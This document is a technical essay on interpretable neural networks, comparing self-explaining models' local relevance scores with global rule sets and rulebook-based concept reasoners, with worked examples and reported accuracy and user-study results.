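On the COMPAS data, the SENN beat a linear model by 3.5 percentage points, but it was predicting the company's risk label, while Rudin's rules predict arrests. The two results are compatible because extra capacity can help a model reproduce a complicated formula without helping it predict what people will do.

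*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) supports Rudin's position with an older example from credit scoring. The statistician Bruce Hoadley found that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. His generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, did better than the opaque models.

Other results show that interpretability can reduce predictive performance. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917 and a generalised additive model 0.900. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious. The size of the loss varies with the task, and most of this evidence comes from tables of meaningful features, not images.

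### Two concepts that must differ

A model with constant weights can't answer "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present and "no" otherwise. If h₁ and h₂ are each +1 when their concept is present and −1 when it is absent, the function f = −h₁h₂ is positive for "yes" and negative for "no".

No constant weights can produce these answers. Let the total be w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b, where a positive total means "yes" and a negative total means "no". The totals for the two "yes" inputs, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), add up to 2b, and so do the totals for the two "no" inputs, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). So b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

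A SENN can solve the task with the relevance scores θ = (−h₂, 0):

| h₁ | h₂ | Score of concept 1 | Contribution of concept 1 | Contribution of concept 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | no |

The scores in every explanation add up exactly, but the presence of concept 1 counts for "yes" in the first row and against it in the third. The only difference between those inputs is concept 2, which gets no credit in either. A user who saw only one row would think concept 2 was irrelevant. With all four rows, the user could work out the rule, but only by comparing the inputs with the answers, without using the scores.

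The stability penalty does show a problem here. If the concepts are the raw inputs, the gradient of f is (−h₂, −h₁) and the scores are (−h₂, 0), so they differ by (0, −h₁), which has a size of 1 at all four inputs. Splitting the credit equally, with θ = (−h₂/2, −h₁/2), reduces the penalty to about 0.71. A network can even reduce it to zero by keeping the scores constant around each of the four inputs and changing them steeply in between, where there are no training examples. The scores at the four inputs can then be the same as in the table, so a penalty of zero doesn't make the explanations any more informative.

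A rule set needs two rules:

- IF concept 1 AND NOT concept 2, THEN yes
- IF concept 2 AND NOT concept 1, THEN yes

Constant weights would also work if the concept encoder supplied a third concept, "exactly one is present". The weights would then be simple, but the encoder would compute this condition where the user can't see it. The complexity of a task has to be in the relevance network, the concept encoder or the length of the rule set, and a user can read it only in the rule set.

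### When the rule set becomes too long

Now suppose there are k concepts and the answer is "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Adding or removing any one concept reverses the answer, so a rule that left out a concept would cover both "yes" and "no" inputs. Each rule therefore needs k conditions and covers a single combination. Half of the 2ᵏ combinations are "yes", so the rule set needs 2ᵏ⁻¹ rules. For ten concepts, that is 512 rules with 5,120 conditions in total, about a hundred times the limit Soegeng and colleagues suggest for a readable rule set.

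A SENN's explanation would still contain only ten concept values and ten scores. For example, concept 1 could have a score of −h₂h₃…h₁₀ and the other nine could have scores of zero. These scores give the right answer for every input, but the explanation is short only because it leaves out the rule.

A local explanation can also be a rule. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a local sufficient reason as a set of features whose current values determine the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In the odd-or-even task, this set must contain all ten concepts, but ten conditions are still readable, unlike the 5,120 in the full rule set. Rudin makes a similar point about logical models, which can be large as a whole while the explanation of each prediction is small. A person given only the rule that applied to her would have a complete and correct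 reason for her result.

The length of a global explanation also depends on what its language can express. "Yes if an odd number of concepts are present" describes the whole model in one sentence, but an OR of ANDs has to list every combination with an odd number of concepts present. Real tasks are often much easier to describe. The rules that Barbiero and colleagues extracted for 200 bird species averaged 3.7 terms.

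### Who needs which explanation

A person affected by one decision, such as a refused loan, mainly wants to know the reasons for it and what she could change. A SENN's contributions give her the reasons, but they don't reliably show what a change would do, because the relevance scores may be different once she has paid off a debt, for example. With a rule set, she can look up both the current decision and the one she would get after the change.

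She may also want to check whether the data about her are correct. Rudin points out that if people make typing errors in 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain at least one. With the three-rule list, she only has to check her age, sex and prior offences. Reading the whole model also shows what it ignores. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

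An auditor may need to confirm that something never happens, such as a lender's model counting an applicant's religion against her. Explanations of individual decisions can't establish this. If 1,000 randomly chosen explanations contain no such case, the auditor can only be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow about 3,000 cases in a million decisions. With a rule set, the auditor can search the conditions for religion. If none of them mention it, religion has no direct effect on any decision, although another feature, such as a postcode, may stand in for it.

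Having the whole formula doesn't always make an audit easy. Suppose a model gives 10 points for feature A and 1 point for feature B, and answers "yes" above 5 points. B has a weight, but it can never change the answer. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the features that matter can be harder for all inputs than for one. For a linear model with yes-or-no features, a program can quickly find the smallest set of features that settles one prediction. Finding the smallest set that settles every prediction is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. For decision trees, the task is hard for one prediction but easy for all predictions together. It is also harder for one prediction in neural networks, though neither version is easy.

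A developer looking for errors can use both kinds of explanation. When the SENN classified a deer as a ship, its explanation pointed to the blue background as a possible cause. The rules that Azzolin and colleagues extracted revealed a whole class of errors, those on graphs with all three shapes.

In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) argue that global explanations are valuable for systems such as self-driving cars, where no expert is present when the model decides and people have to check its reasoning beforehand. When an expert such as a doctor is present, an explanation of the current case becomes more useful.

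### Which explanations help people predict a model?

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tested local and global explanations with 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. The participants looked at 40 images and guessed whether an image classifier would label each one "zebra". All received basic information about the classifier, including its accuracy and some training examples. One group received no explanations. Another saw how much concepts such as "striped" and "horse shape" generally mattered for the "zebra" class. A third saw this plus the same concepts' scores for each image.

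| Explanations | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Global only | 65% |
| Global and local | 82% |

Participants who received the local scores agreed with one another much more about what the classifier would do. The global explanations alone did not help and may have done slight harm.

This result is weaker evidence for local explanations than it seems. Schrouff and colleagues note that the task was inherently local and that many of the images were borderline cases. No group received local explanations alone, so the study can't show whether the global ones added anything in the third group.

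A more serious problem is that the local scores came from running the classifier on the image in question. They measured how much each concept changed the predicted probability of "zebra", so high scores were a strong hint that the classifier had predicted "zebra". The participants may have inferred the answer from the explanation instead of learning how the classifier works. On the 11 images that the classifier got wrong, where understanding it would have been most useful, their accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, not a significant difference.

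The global explanation was also much less informative than a rule set. It gave the average importance of each concept, which isn't enough to calculate the answer for a new image. A user who can recognise the concepts can calculate it from a rule set. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested rule sets on people, but compared them only with rule lists, which are also global. Neither study compared a SENN's explanations with a rule set.

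### A SENN with constant weights

To test whether simplicity reduces capacity, one can take a strong image network and make its last step the same for every input. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) does this with a version of the SENN that has constant weights and uses 50 learned features as its concepts. Each feature has a weight of +1, −1 or 0 for each class, multiplied by a shared scale. A class has about five non-zero weights on average, so the last step for 200 bird species is a table with about 1,000 non-zero entries, plus a constant for each species.

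They build the model in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, with a penalty if the features that matter most for a class respond to the same part of the image.
2. Select 50 of its features. The ResNet-50 network they used has 2,048.
3. Fit a new final layer to these features. Keep only the largest weights, five per class on average, and replace each with plus or minus their average size.
4. Freeze the final layer and train the rest of the network, so that the features adapt to it.

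The method runs steps 3 and 4 four times. Because several classes share each feature, step 4 pushes the features towards properties that those classes have in common. If a feature was linked to a class because of a coincidence in the data, that link then becomes less useful, and the next round can drop it.

The equal weights also change the features the model learns. If a feature counts equally for six species, making it stronger raises all six totals by the same amount, so it can't distinguish those species from each other. The most important feature supplied an average of 47% of the total effect on the predicted bird species without the equal weights, and 30% with them.

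The table shows the accuracy of the ResNet-50 versions. For the last column, each species had a typical background in the training photographs but not in the test photographs, so a model that relied on backgrounds would do badly.

| | Birds | ImageNet | Birds with misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.7% | 76.1% | 39.4% |
| Q-SENN | 85.9% | 74.3% | 67.3% |

The constant weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on the birds, or about 46 more errors on 5,774 test photographs, and by 1.8 points on ImageNet. They helped greatly when the backgrounds were misleading. Norrenbrock and colleagues explain that the sparse model lacked the capacity to learn all the false associations and had to use more general features.

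These results show that a classifier doesn't need input-dependent weights to be accurate on these tasks. They don't refute Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's claim about capacity, because only Q-SENN's last step is simple. A deep network computes the 50 features, and these can include one such as "exactly one is present" when constant weights wouldn't be enough without it. A user can see from the table of weights which features count towards a species, but not what makes a feature respond.

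Q-SENN also has no decoder, so its concepts aren't trained to reconstruct the image. Norrenbrock and colleagues measure the concepts' fidelity by prediction accuracy, arguing that an accurate prediction requires the relevant information. Leaving out the decoder saves computation and avoids rewarding irrelevant detail, but accuracy alone can't rule out concepts that merely encode the answer.

For example, suppose each species has its own set of five features with a weight of +1. An opaque classifier inside the network could choose a species and switch on its five features. The chosen species would then get five points and every other species at most four. The explanation would be an arbitrary code for the species, which is another form of the class-score shortcut.

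There is some evidence that training didn't produce such a code. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how strongly each feature responded to the labelled bird attribute that matched it best. The average was 2.2 for Q-SENN, 1.0 for the ordinary network and 3.0 for a concept bottleneck model, which was trained on such labels. But they tested no users, and they say only experiments with people can measure how interpretable the model is.

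Two later models make the table easier to read. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) object that Q-SENN's classes are hard to compare because they have different numbers of features, negative weights and separate constants. In QPM, every class has exactly five features, each with a weight of 1, and no two classes have the same five. An optimisation program assigns features to classes and avoids choosing similar features.

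A single rule set makes some mistakes predictable. One QPM distinguishes Rottweilers from Dobermans by a single feature, which responds to the head. A developer could infer that the model might confuse the two breeds when the head is hidden, and it did misclassify a Doberman whose head was not visible. A local explanation of a typical Doberman would list the head among five features without showing that the other four also count towards "Rottweiler".

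CHiQPM, the most recent of these models, reached 85.3% accuracy on the birds and 75.3% on ImageNet, compared with 86.6% and 76.1% for an ordinary network under the same conditions. It also uses its global table to build a local explanation for each input. For a photograph of a bronzed cowbird whose red eye was hard to see, the model detected the features shared by several black birds but found too little evidence to choose among them. It can then output the whole group instead of a single species.

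Norrenbrock and colleagues can size these groups to contain the right species in a chosen share of cases. To contain it for 90% of the bird photographs, the groups need an average of 1.73 species, compared with 1.32 for a standard method that ignores the features. For 95%, they need 9.05, compared with 2.41. Keeping the groups readable therefore makes them much larger when the user wants few errors.

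### Do many local explanations add up to a global one?

The other way to get a global explanation is to keep the SENN's input-dependent weights and summarise many of its explanations. Schrouff and colleagues warn that simply averaging the scores from many images doesn't show which pixels matter for a class. The two-concept example shows that the problem remains even when the inputs are meaningful concepts. Over the four inputs, concept 1's relevance scores and contributions both average zero, and judging by the averages, neither concept seems to matter.

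Nowosadko and colleagues tried to avoid this with the SENN they trained to connect mobile devices to base stations. They ran it for 18,000 time steps and removed the actions that had no effect because the device was out of range. For each remaining decision, they calculated sway scores, which show how much each measurement favoured the chosen action over its strongest alternative. For each action, they then grouped decisions with similar scores into two to six clusters and averaged the scores within each cluster. The clusters can separate cases where a model chooses the same action for different reasons.

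For connecting to or disconnecting from the third base station, this produced two clusters. In the first, signal strength strongly favoured the action, while the number of devices already at that station counted against it. In the second, little mattered besides the signal from the first station and whether the device was connected to it, which surprised the researchers. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones, was only 0.433. The researchers concluded that the second cluster was probably not a distinct pattern.

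Clear clusters would not prove that the summary is good either. In the two-concept example, both "yes" inputs have the same contributions, +1 from concept 1 and 0 from concept 2. They would form a tight cluster, but its average would not show that the concepts have to differ.

Nowosadko and colleagues checked their summary against three post-hoc methods. It correlated strongly with DeepLIFT and with a method that multiplies each input by its gradient, but at best weakly with a version of SHAP. The agreement with the gradient method is not independent confirmation, because the stability penalty trains the relevance scores to match the gradient, so multiplying either one by the inputs should give similar results.

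The summary also covers only the situations in 15 simulated runs. Each device observes 13 measurements, three of which are yes-or-no connection statuses. Even if the other ten were rounded to four levels each, there would be more than 8 million combinations, and three devices over 18,000 time steps can encounter fewer than 1% of them. Many of the others may never occur, but a rare combination, such as two stations failing at once, may be what an operator wants to check. Consecutive steps are also very similar, so the runs are weaker evidence than 18,000 independent decisions would be.

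Bassan and colleagues prove that local explanations can be combined into one kind of global explanation. Here, a local explanation is a set of features that could change the prediction for a given input if their values changed. The smallest set that shares at least one feature with every local explanation, across all possible inputs, is also the smallest set that determines every prediction. This holds only if every possible input is included. In the rule set for handwritten 7s, for example, adding a crossbar doesn't change the prediction if the image already has a diagonal stroke and no bottom bar, so someone who studied only such images would wrongly leave the crossbar out of the global set.

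Even the complete list shows only which features matter, not how. For the two-concept task, it would contain both concepts but not the rule that exactly one must be present. An operator has to run the mobile-network SENN to find out what it would do in a new situation, because the relevance network that sets the scores is still opaque.

When Nowosadko and colleagues strengthened the stability penalty by increasing λ, the SENN became easier to summarise, with a significantly better average silhouette score. But the reward fell in this case, as we would expect from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's argument about capacity.

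## Can a network pick a rule for each input and still be inspected as a whole?

A SENN's explanations don't describe the whole model, because its relevance network can produce new scores for every new input. Several later models also treat each input differently, but they explain a prediction with an if-then rule instead of a list of scores. A user can read little of such a model in advance if its network generates a new rule for each input, but can read every rule the model could apply if the network picks from a fixed list.

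### Rules tested on the training data

*Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2022) presents SELOR, which replaces the last layer of an ordinary network with a rule generator. For a restaurant review, the generator might choose "IF the review contains 'awesome' AND 'tasty', THEN positive". It can choose only conditions that the review satisfies.

Let α stand for the conditions of a rule, x for the input, y for the class and b for a person's beliefs about what a good rule looks like. SELOR splits its prediction into three factors:

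p(y | x, b) ∝ Σ p(b | α) p(y | α) p(α | x)

The sum runs over the possible rules, but in practice SELOR draws a single rule for each input.

- p(b | α) is zero if the rule has a form that the designer has forbidden, for example because it is too long.
- p(y | α) is the confidence that an input satisfying the conditions belongs to class y.
- p(α | x) is the rule generator.

The middle factor doesn't contain x, so once the generator has chosen a rule, nothing else in the review can affect the prediction, and the same rule always leads to the same prediction. In a SENN, the prediction can change even when the concepts stay the same, because the scores can change.

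SELOR calculates a rule's confidence from the whole training set. If 90 of the 100 training reviews that satisfy a rule are positive, the raw confidence is 0.9. With K classes and a learned constant β, SELOR adds β to the number of positive reviews and Kβ to the total, which pulls the confidence of rare rules towards even odds. With two classes and a β of 1, the confidence becomes 91/102, or 0.89. A rule with only two matching reviews, both positive, gets 3/4 instead of 1. The experiments had 6.25 trillion possible rules, too many to count the matches for each, so Lee and colleagues counted them for about 10,000 rules and trained a second network to estimate the rest.

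Lee and colleagues chose local rules because global explanations of deep models usually can't match the models' predictive power. They added SELOR to two language models, each on two text tasks, and to a small network that predicts income from census-style records. The average area under the precision-recall curve (100 is perfect) was 77.97 with SELOR and 77.98 for the same networks without rules. The SENN's five scores average 74.79.

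Nine native English speakers then judged whether the explanations were reasonable grounds for the predictions, on 50 reviews and 50 income records each.

| Method | Good explanations, reviews | Good explanations, income |
|---|---|---|
| SELOR | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| LIME | 89.8% | 42.7% |
| SENN | 34.4% | 46.0% |

For one glowing review of a dentist, SELOR's explanation was "amazing, relaxing, comfortable, enjoyable", and the SENN's was "about". Participants saw every explanation as a plain list of features, without the SENN's scores, which may have put the SENN at a disadvantage. In a smaller study, three annotators guessed the class from the explanation alone. Their guesses matched the model's predictions with an F1 score of 73.3 for SELOR and 54.5 for the SENN.

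SELOR doesn't explain its choice of rule. A review that calls the food awesome and the service terrible satisfies one rule for "positive" and another for "negative", and the opaque generator selects which one to use. Users also can't read all the rules in advance, because there are trillions of them and each applies to few inputs. "Awesome AND tasty", for example, applies to only 0.37% of the reviews. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that SELOR can't guarantee similar explanations for inputs with similar raw features.

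The rules helped with debugging. Many explanations for positive reviews contained the word "vegas", so Lee and colleagues banned it without retraining the model. In some of the 169 affected reviews, the generator switched to a more sensible word, such as "tasteless". But the model then misclassified a review with no obvious sign of sentiment, which suggests that "vegas" had been useful evidence.

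### A rule written from concepts

SELOR's conditions in these experiments are ready-made features such as words. The Deep Concept Reasoner, from *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* by Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), builds its rules from concepts, so it also works on images. It represents each concept both as a truth value between 0 and 1 and as an embedding, a list of numbers that can hold more detail but that people can't interpret.

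For each class, two small networks take a concept's embedding as input. One determines whether the concept is relevant, and the other whether it should be present or absent. Their outputs form the rule, which the model then applies to the concepts' truth values alone.

The paper's example defines a banana using the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow". Bananas can be soft or hard, so the rule is "NOT round AND yellow". Suppose the truth values for a photograph are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9.

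| Concept | Truth value | Relevance | Role | Condition | Truth of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | none | 1.0 |
| Round | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | NOT round | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | yellow | 0.9 |

This is fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. NOT subtracts a truth value from 1, and AND takes the lowest of the values it joins, so the photograph shows a banana to a degree of 0.8. An irrelevant concept counts as 1 and therefore can't lower the result. In symbols, if rᵢ is the relevance of concept i and ℓᵢ is the truth value of the concept or its negation, the prediction is

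ŷ = minᵢ max(1 − rᵢ, ℓᵢ)

The Deep Concept Reasoner recovered the correct rules, such as "concept 1 AND NOT concept 2", on the task where exactly one of two concepts must be present. A SENN's scores can fail to explain this task.

It also learned to add two handwritten digits with 97.4% accuracy without being given concept labels or the rules of addition. Four systems that were given those rules scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. On the hardest datasets, its ROC AUC was up to about 25% better than that of interpretable models such as decision trees. Barbiero and colleagues found that this advantage was greatest when the embeddings held more information than the truth values. The rule a user reads contains only concepts, but the choice of that rule can depend on details in the embeddings that the user can't interpret.

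### Joining the rules with OR

To describe the whole model, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules it produces for the training data, round their values to true or false, and join them with OR. For the digits, this gives formulas such as "the sum is 17 if the digits are 9 and 8, or 8 and 9". They say the result is an approximation and may not match the model's exact reasoning.

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* that nobody can inspect the global behaviour of a model that generates its rules one example at a time. A new input may produce a rule that no training example produced. For example, if every banana in the training data was yellow or green, the network might generate a new rule for a photograph of a peeled banana, and the joined formula would not contain that rule.

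The joined formula can also misclassify an input when the network produces no new rules. Suppose the network produced "NOT round AND NOT yellow" for a green banana. A cucumber satisfies this rule, so the joined formula classifies it as a banana. But given the cucumber, the network may produce "NOT round AND yellow", which is false for a cucumber, and correctly classify it as not a banana. The joined formula makes this error because joining the rules with OR does not record which inputs each rule was for.

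*Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models*, by Debot and Marra, points out the further problem that many rules give the same answer. If an object is yellow and not round, the model can answer "yes" with "yellow", "NOT round" or both. In general, a rule holds for an input if, for each concept, it either matches the input or leaves the concept out. With k concepts there are therefore 2ᵏ such rules, or 1,024 for ten concepts. Accuracy on the training data does not distinguish between them.

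The designer has to influence the choice with a setting that controls how many concepts count as relevant. With a low setting, the rules Debot and Marra found for "the sum is 3" included "the first digit is not a 7". With a high setting, the model found exactly the four correct pairs of digits. Someone who didn't already know how to add would struggle to tell which setting to trust.

### A fixed rulebook

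The Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which Debot and colleagues designed to solve this problem, learns a short list of rules and can't apply any others. It has four parts:

1. The concept encoder gives each concept a probability. It learns from concept labels, as in a concept bottleneck model.
2. The rulebook holds a fixed number of rules for each class, between 3 and 20 in the main experiments. A rule gives every concept one of three roles: it must be present, it must be absent, or it is irrelevant.
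3. The rule selector, a neural network, reads the input and gives each rule in the rulebook a probability.
4. The rule evaluation applies the rules to the concepts. It is pure logic, with nothing to learn.

The model learns the first three parts together. During training, each role is a set of three probabilities. Afterwards, the program keeps only the most likely role, so each entry in the rulebook becomes a single rule.

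The probability of "yes" is

p(yes | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) Πᵢ vᵢₛ

where p(s | x) is the selector's probability for rule s. If pᵢ is the probability of concept i, then vᵢₛ is pᵢ if rule s requires the concept, 1 − pᵢ if the rule forbids it, and 1 if the concept is irrelevant.

Suppose the two rules for recognising a handwritten 7 are "diagonal stroke AND NOT bottom bar" and "crossbar", and the selector picks them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the concept probabilities are 0.9 for the stroke, 0.1 for the bottom bar and 0.2 for the crossbar, the stroke rule holds with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81 and the crossbar rule with probability 0.2. The answer is therefore "7" with probability 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.69.

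In their experiments, Debot and colleagues first rounded the concept probabilities to 0 or 1 to prevent leakage. With this rounding, the stroke rule holds, the crossbar rule fails, and the probability of a 7 is 0.8.

### What a user can prove in advance

The model's behaviour on every input fits into one formula:

yes ⇔ (rule 1 selected AND rule 1 holds) OR (rule 2 selected AND rule 2 holds) OR …

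A rule counts here only if the selector picks it, whereas an ordinary rule set outputs "yes" whenever any rule holds. Nobody can read the selector, so a proof has to allow for every choice it could make. The output is certain to be "no" if every rule fails and "yes" if every rule holds. Otherwise, it depends on which rule the selector picks.

Debot and colleagues illustrate the formula with a rulebook that contains the rules "A" and "A AND NOT B":

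| A | B | Rule "A" | Rule "A AND NOT B" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | holds | holds | yes |
| true | true | holds | fails | depends on the selector |
| false | true or false | fails | fails | no |

A user can prove from this that the model never answers "yes" without A. A program called a model checker can find such proofs automatically. Debot and colleagues used a simple checker that tries every combination of concepts.

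Debot and colleagues applied it to a model that labels photographs of celebrities as having wavy hair, having black hair or being male, using 12 other attributes as concepts. They report that the model never predicts wavy hair for a person it predicts is bald. Two of the three rules for wavy hair require that the person is not bald. The third requires all 12 concepts at once, including baldness, blond hair and brown hair. They treat this rule as one that can never hold, because nobody is both bald and blond. But the encoder predicts each concept separately, so nothing in the model rules out that combination. The proof therefore needs the extra assumption that the encoder will never predict all 12 concepts together.

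On the same assumption, the model can never label a bald person as male, because both of the usable rules for "male" require that the person is not bald. Debot and colleagues don't mention this, but anyone can find it by reading the published rules. This is a good argument for having a rulebook, since a SENN could make the same mistake and a user would have to come across a photograph of a bald man to notice it.

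Such proofs apply only to predicted concepts. If the encoder fails to detect that a man in a photograph is bald, the model can still predict that he has wavy hair.

### Accuracy

Debot and colleagues compared their model with seven others. The table includes three of them: an opaque network without concepts, the Deep Concept Reasoner, and a concept bottleneck model whose final step is an ordinary neural network. For the fourth column, they removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1.

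| Model | Celebrities | Birds | Digit sums | Digit sums, no 0 or 1 | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | 63.17 | 60.07 | 97.25 | 94.65 | 85.14 |
| Opaque network | 65.33 | 64.07 | 83.26 | 83.26 | 88.67 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 35.65 | 50.00 | 90.70 | 92.24 | 67.30 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 50.29 | 55.83 | 97.41 | 72.51 | 83.70 |

The celebrity score is the percentage of photographs with all three labels correct. The bird score is a ROC AUC for ten species, so 50 is no better than guessing. The remaining scores are ordinary accuracies.

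The rulebook model scored two to four points lower than the opaque network on celebrities, birds and reviews, but much higher than the Deep Concept Reasoner on all three. The Deep Concept Reasoner may have been at a disadvantage because it received rounded truth values instead of the values between 0 and 1 that it normally uses. The bird scores are weak evidence about any of the models, because even the opaque network did little better than guessing and all the models worked from a fixed summary of each photograph by a small pre-trained network.

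### A readable rulebook can be empty

The model's accuracy stayed high even when Debot and colleagues cut the celebrity concepts down to a single, nearly useless one, "five o'clock shadow". The model can't tell from stubble whether a person has wavy hair, so it must have got that information from somewhere else.

It came through the selector. Debot and colleagues prove that their model can imitate any yes-or-no classifier, whatever its concepts are, if the rulebook contains three trivial rules:

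- Always answer "yes".
- Answer "yes" if every concept is present.
- Answer "yes" if every concept is absent.

The selector can produce either answer for any input. It picks the rule that always holds to answer "yes", and to answer "no" it picks the rule that requires every concept to be present or, if they all are, the rule that requires them all to be absent. A user could therefore understand the whole rulebook and learn nothing about how the model decides, as with the class-score shortcut in a SENN.

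This happened in practice when stubble was the only concept. The model learned the same three rules for each label: it always applies, it applies if there is stubble, and it applies if there is no stubble. Debot and colleagues say these rules can't be considered meaningful, but that it makes sense for the model to learn them when it has only one concept.

The selector can also make part of the decision even when the rules look sensible. Without concepts for the digits 0 and 1, the images "3 and 1" and "3 and 0" have identical concept values, because in both one digit is a 3 and the other is unknown. The model has the same rule for "the sum is 4" and "the sum is 3", which requires a 3 and no other known digit. The selector therefore has to recognise the unknown digit and, for the wrong sum, pick a rule that the input doesn't satisfy. When the answer is 4, the user correctly reads that one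 digit is a 3, but not that the other is a 1, which decided the answer.

In another experiment, Debot and colleagues filled the rulebook with rules from a decision tree and prevented the model from learning any of its own. The model still predicted the sentiment of reviews better than the tree did with the same rules. The improvement came from the selector, whose workings people cannot read.

This also limits what users can achieve by editing the rules. Debot and colleagues let experts add rules during training or change a concept's role, and suggest that experts could use this to remove bias. For example, a lender could make religion irrelevant in every rule. But the selector reads the whole input, so it could still pick a rule that fails when an applicant belongs to one religion, and a rule that holds when the applicant doesn't.

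One remedy is to give the selector only the concepts as input. Debot and colleagues did this for the digit sums when they had concepts for all ten digits. If the concepts are also rounded, the answer depends only on the rounded values, and a user with a short list of concepts could tabulate the answer for every combination. But the model can then no longer match an opaque network when important concepts are missing.

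### Rules that have to describe the input

Debot and colleagues chose a different remedy, which leaves the selector alone and makes trivial rules less attractive. Whenever the correct answer is "yes", the selected rule should describe the concepts that are actually present. They add a reconstruction term to the training objective, which multiplies together one factor for each concept:

- 1 if the rule gives the concept its true value
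- 0.5 if the rule treats the concept as irrelevant
- 0 if the rule contradicts the concept's true value

Suppose there are three concepts, and the selector uses the same rule for two inputs with the concept patterns (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Training maximises the sum of the logarithms of the scores, which is equivalent to maximising their product.

| Rule | Score for (1, 1, 0) | Score for (1, 0, 0) | Product |
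|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| yes, irrelevant, no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| irrelevant, irrelevant, irrelevant | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.016 |

The second rule scores highest because it keeps what the two inputs have in common and drops the concept on which they differ. The rule that always holds scores poorly, and with 12 concepts it would score only 1/4,096 for each input.

The term works only together with the ordinary task loss, because each settles cases that the other leaves open. During training, a role is a mixture of "present", "absent" and "irrelevant" with probabilities P, N and I, which add up to 1. If a concept is present in one of the two inputs and absent in the other, its reconstruction score is

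(0.5I + P)(0.5I + N) = ¼(1 − (P − N)²)

This is highest whenever P equals N, so a rule that is half "present" and half "absent" does as well as one that treats the concept as irrelevant. The task loss rules out that mixture, because the probability of answering "yes" to both inputs is (1 − N)(1 − P), which is highest only when P and N are both zero. If the concept is present in both inputs, the task loss is equally low for "present" and "irrelevant", and the reconstruction term favours "present".

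The size of the rulebook matters too, because a rule becomes general only if it has to cover several patterns. In an example by Debot and Marra, a car has to stop at a red light, whatever the weather. A model with room for two rules learns "red AND cloudy" and "red AND NOT cloudy", while a model with room for one learns "red".

SENN's reconstruction penalty has a similar purpose, but it also rewards concepts for capturing irrelevant detail, such as a large background. A rule only has to reproduce concepts that people have chosen, so it doesn't need to describe the sky unless the sky is one of them. However, the training data need labels for all of those concepts.

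Describing the input also makes rules longer. The published rule for the sooty albatross requires 19 concepts, such as a black crown and grey legs, to be present and the other 93 to be absent. The entropy-based network's rules for bird species were far shorter. Long rules also fail easily. The encoder predicted 86% of the bird concepts correctly, so it got about 16 of the 112 wrong in an average photograph, and a single error makes the albatross rule fail. This may be one reason for the low bird score.

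The term doesn't fully prevent empty rulebooks either. Of the seven rules for "negative" in the rulebook for restaurant reviews, one always holds and three never can, because they require the food to be good, bad and unmentioned at once. The selector can give any answer using only these four rules. Since one rule always holds, nobody can prove that the model calls a review negative only under certain conditions. A user can at least see this by reading the rulebook, which isn't possible with a relevance network.

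The rules for "male" show a less obvious version of the problem. The shorter of the two usable rules requires only that the person be neither bald nor blond, which is true of many women. To avoid labelling these women as male, the selector has to pick a rule that fails for them. It can do this freely because the reconstruction term applies only when the correct answer is "yes". For the same reason, the rule a user sees after a "no" may be arbitrary. Debot and colleagues list explanations for negative answers as future work.

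### Rules for the concepts themselves

In all these models, the concepts come from an opaque encoder. If the Concept-based Memory Reasoner predicts that a bird has a black throat, its rules can't explain why. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, by Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), adds rules that predict concepts from other concepts. One rule learned for birds is "IF NOT yellow throat, THEN black throat".

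The model learns an order for the concepts, and a concept's rules can use only earlier concepts, so no concept can depend on itself. An encoder predicts the concepts at the start of the order, called source concepts, directly from the image. For each later concept, a selector picks a rule, which the model applies to the concepts already predicted. The rules for the final answer work the same way.

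An advantage of this design is that correcting one concept can update others. If a user corrects "yellow throat", the model can update "black throat" and everything that depends on it. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the same correction would change the final answer but no other concept. In the experiments, corrections improved the remaining concepts far more than in a network that predicts each concept separately, and accuracy without corrections was similar to that of other models.

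Experts can also supply rules before training. Debot and colleagues gave the model rules that define 18 of its concepts in terms of 10 others, in a version of the digit task that treated the sums as concepts too. The model then stayed accurate with far fewer labels, because a label for one of the 18 also gave information about the concepts in its rule.

A user can check properties that span several levels, for example that the model never predicts white wings or the class "pigeon" for a bird with black wings. But the hierarchy adds hidden choices, because every concept after the source concepts has its own selector. These selectors take the earlier concepts and an embedding of the image as input.

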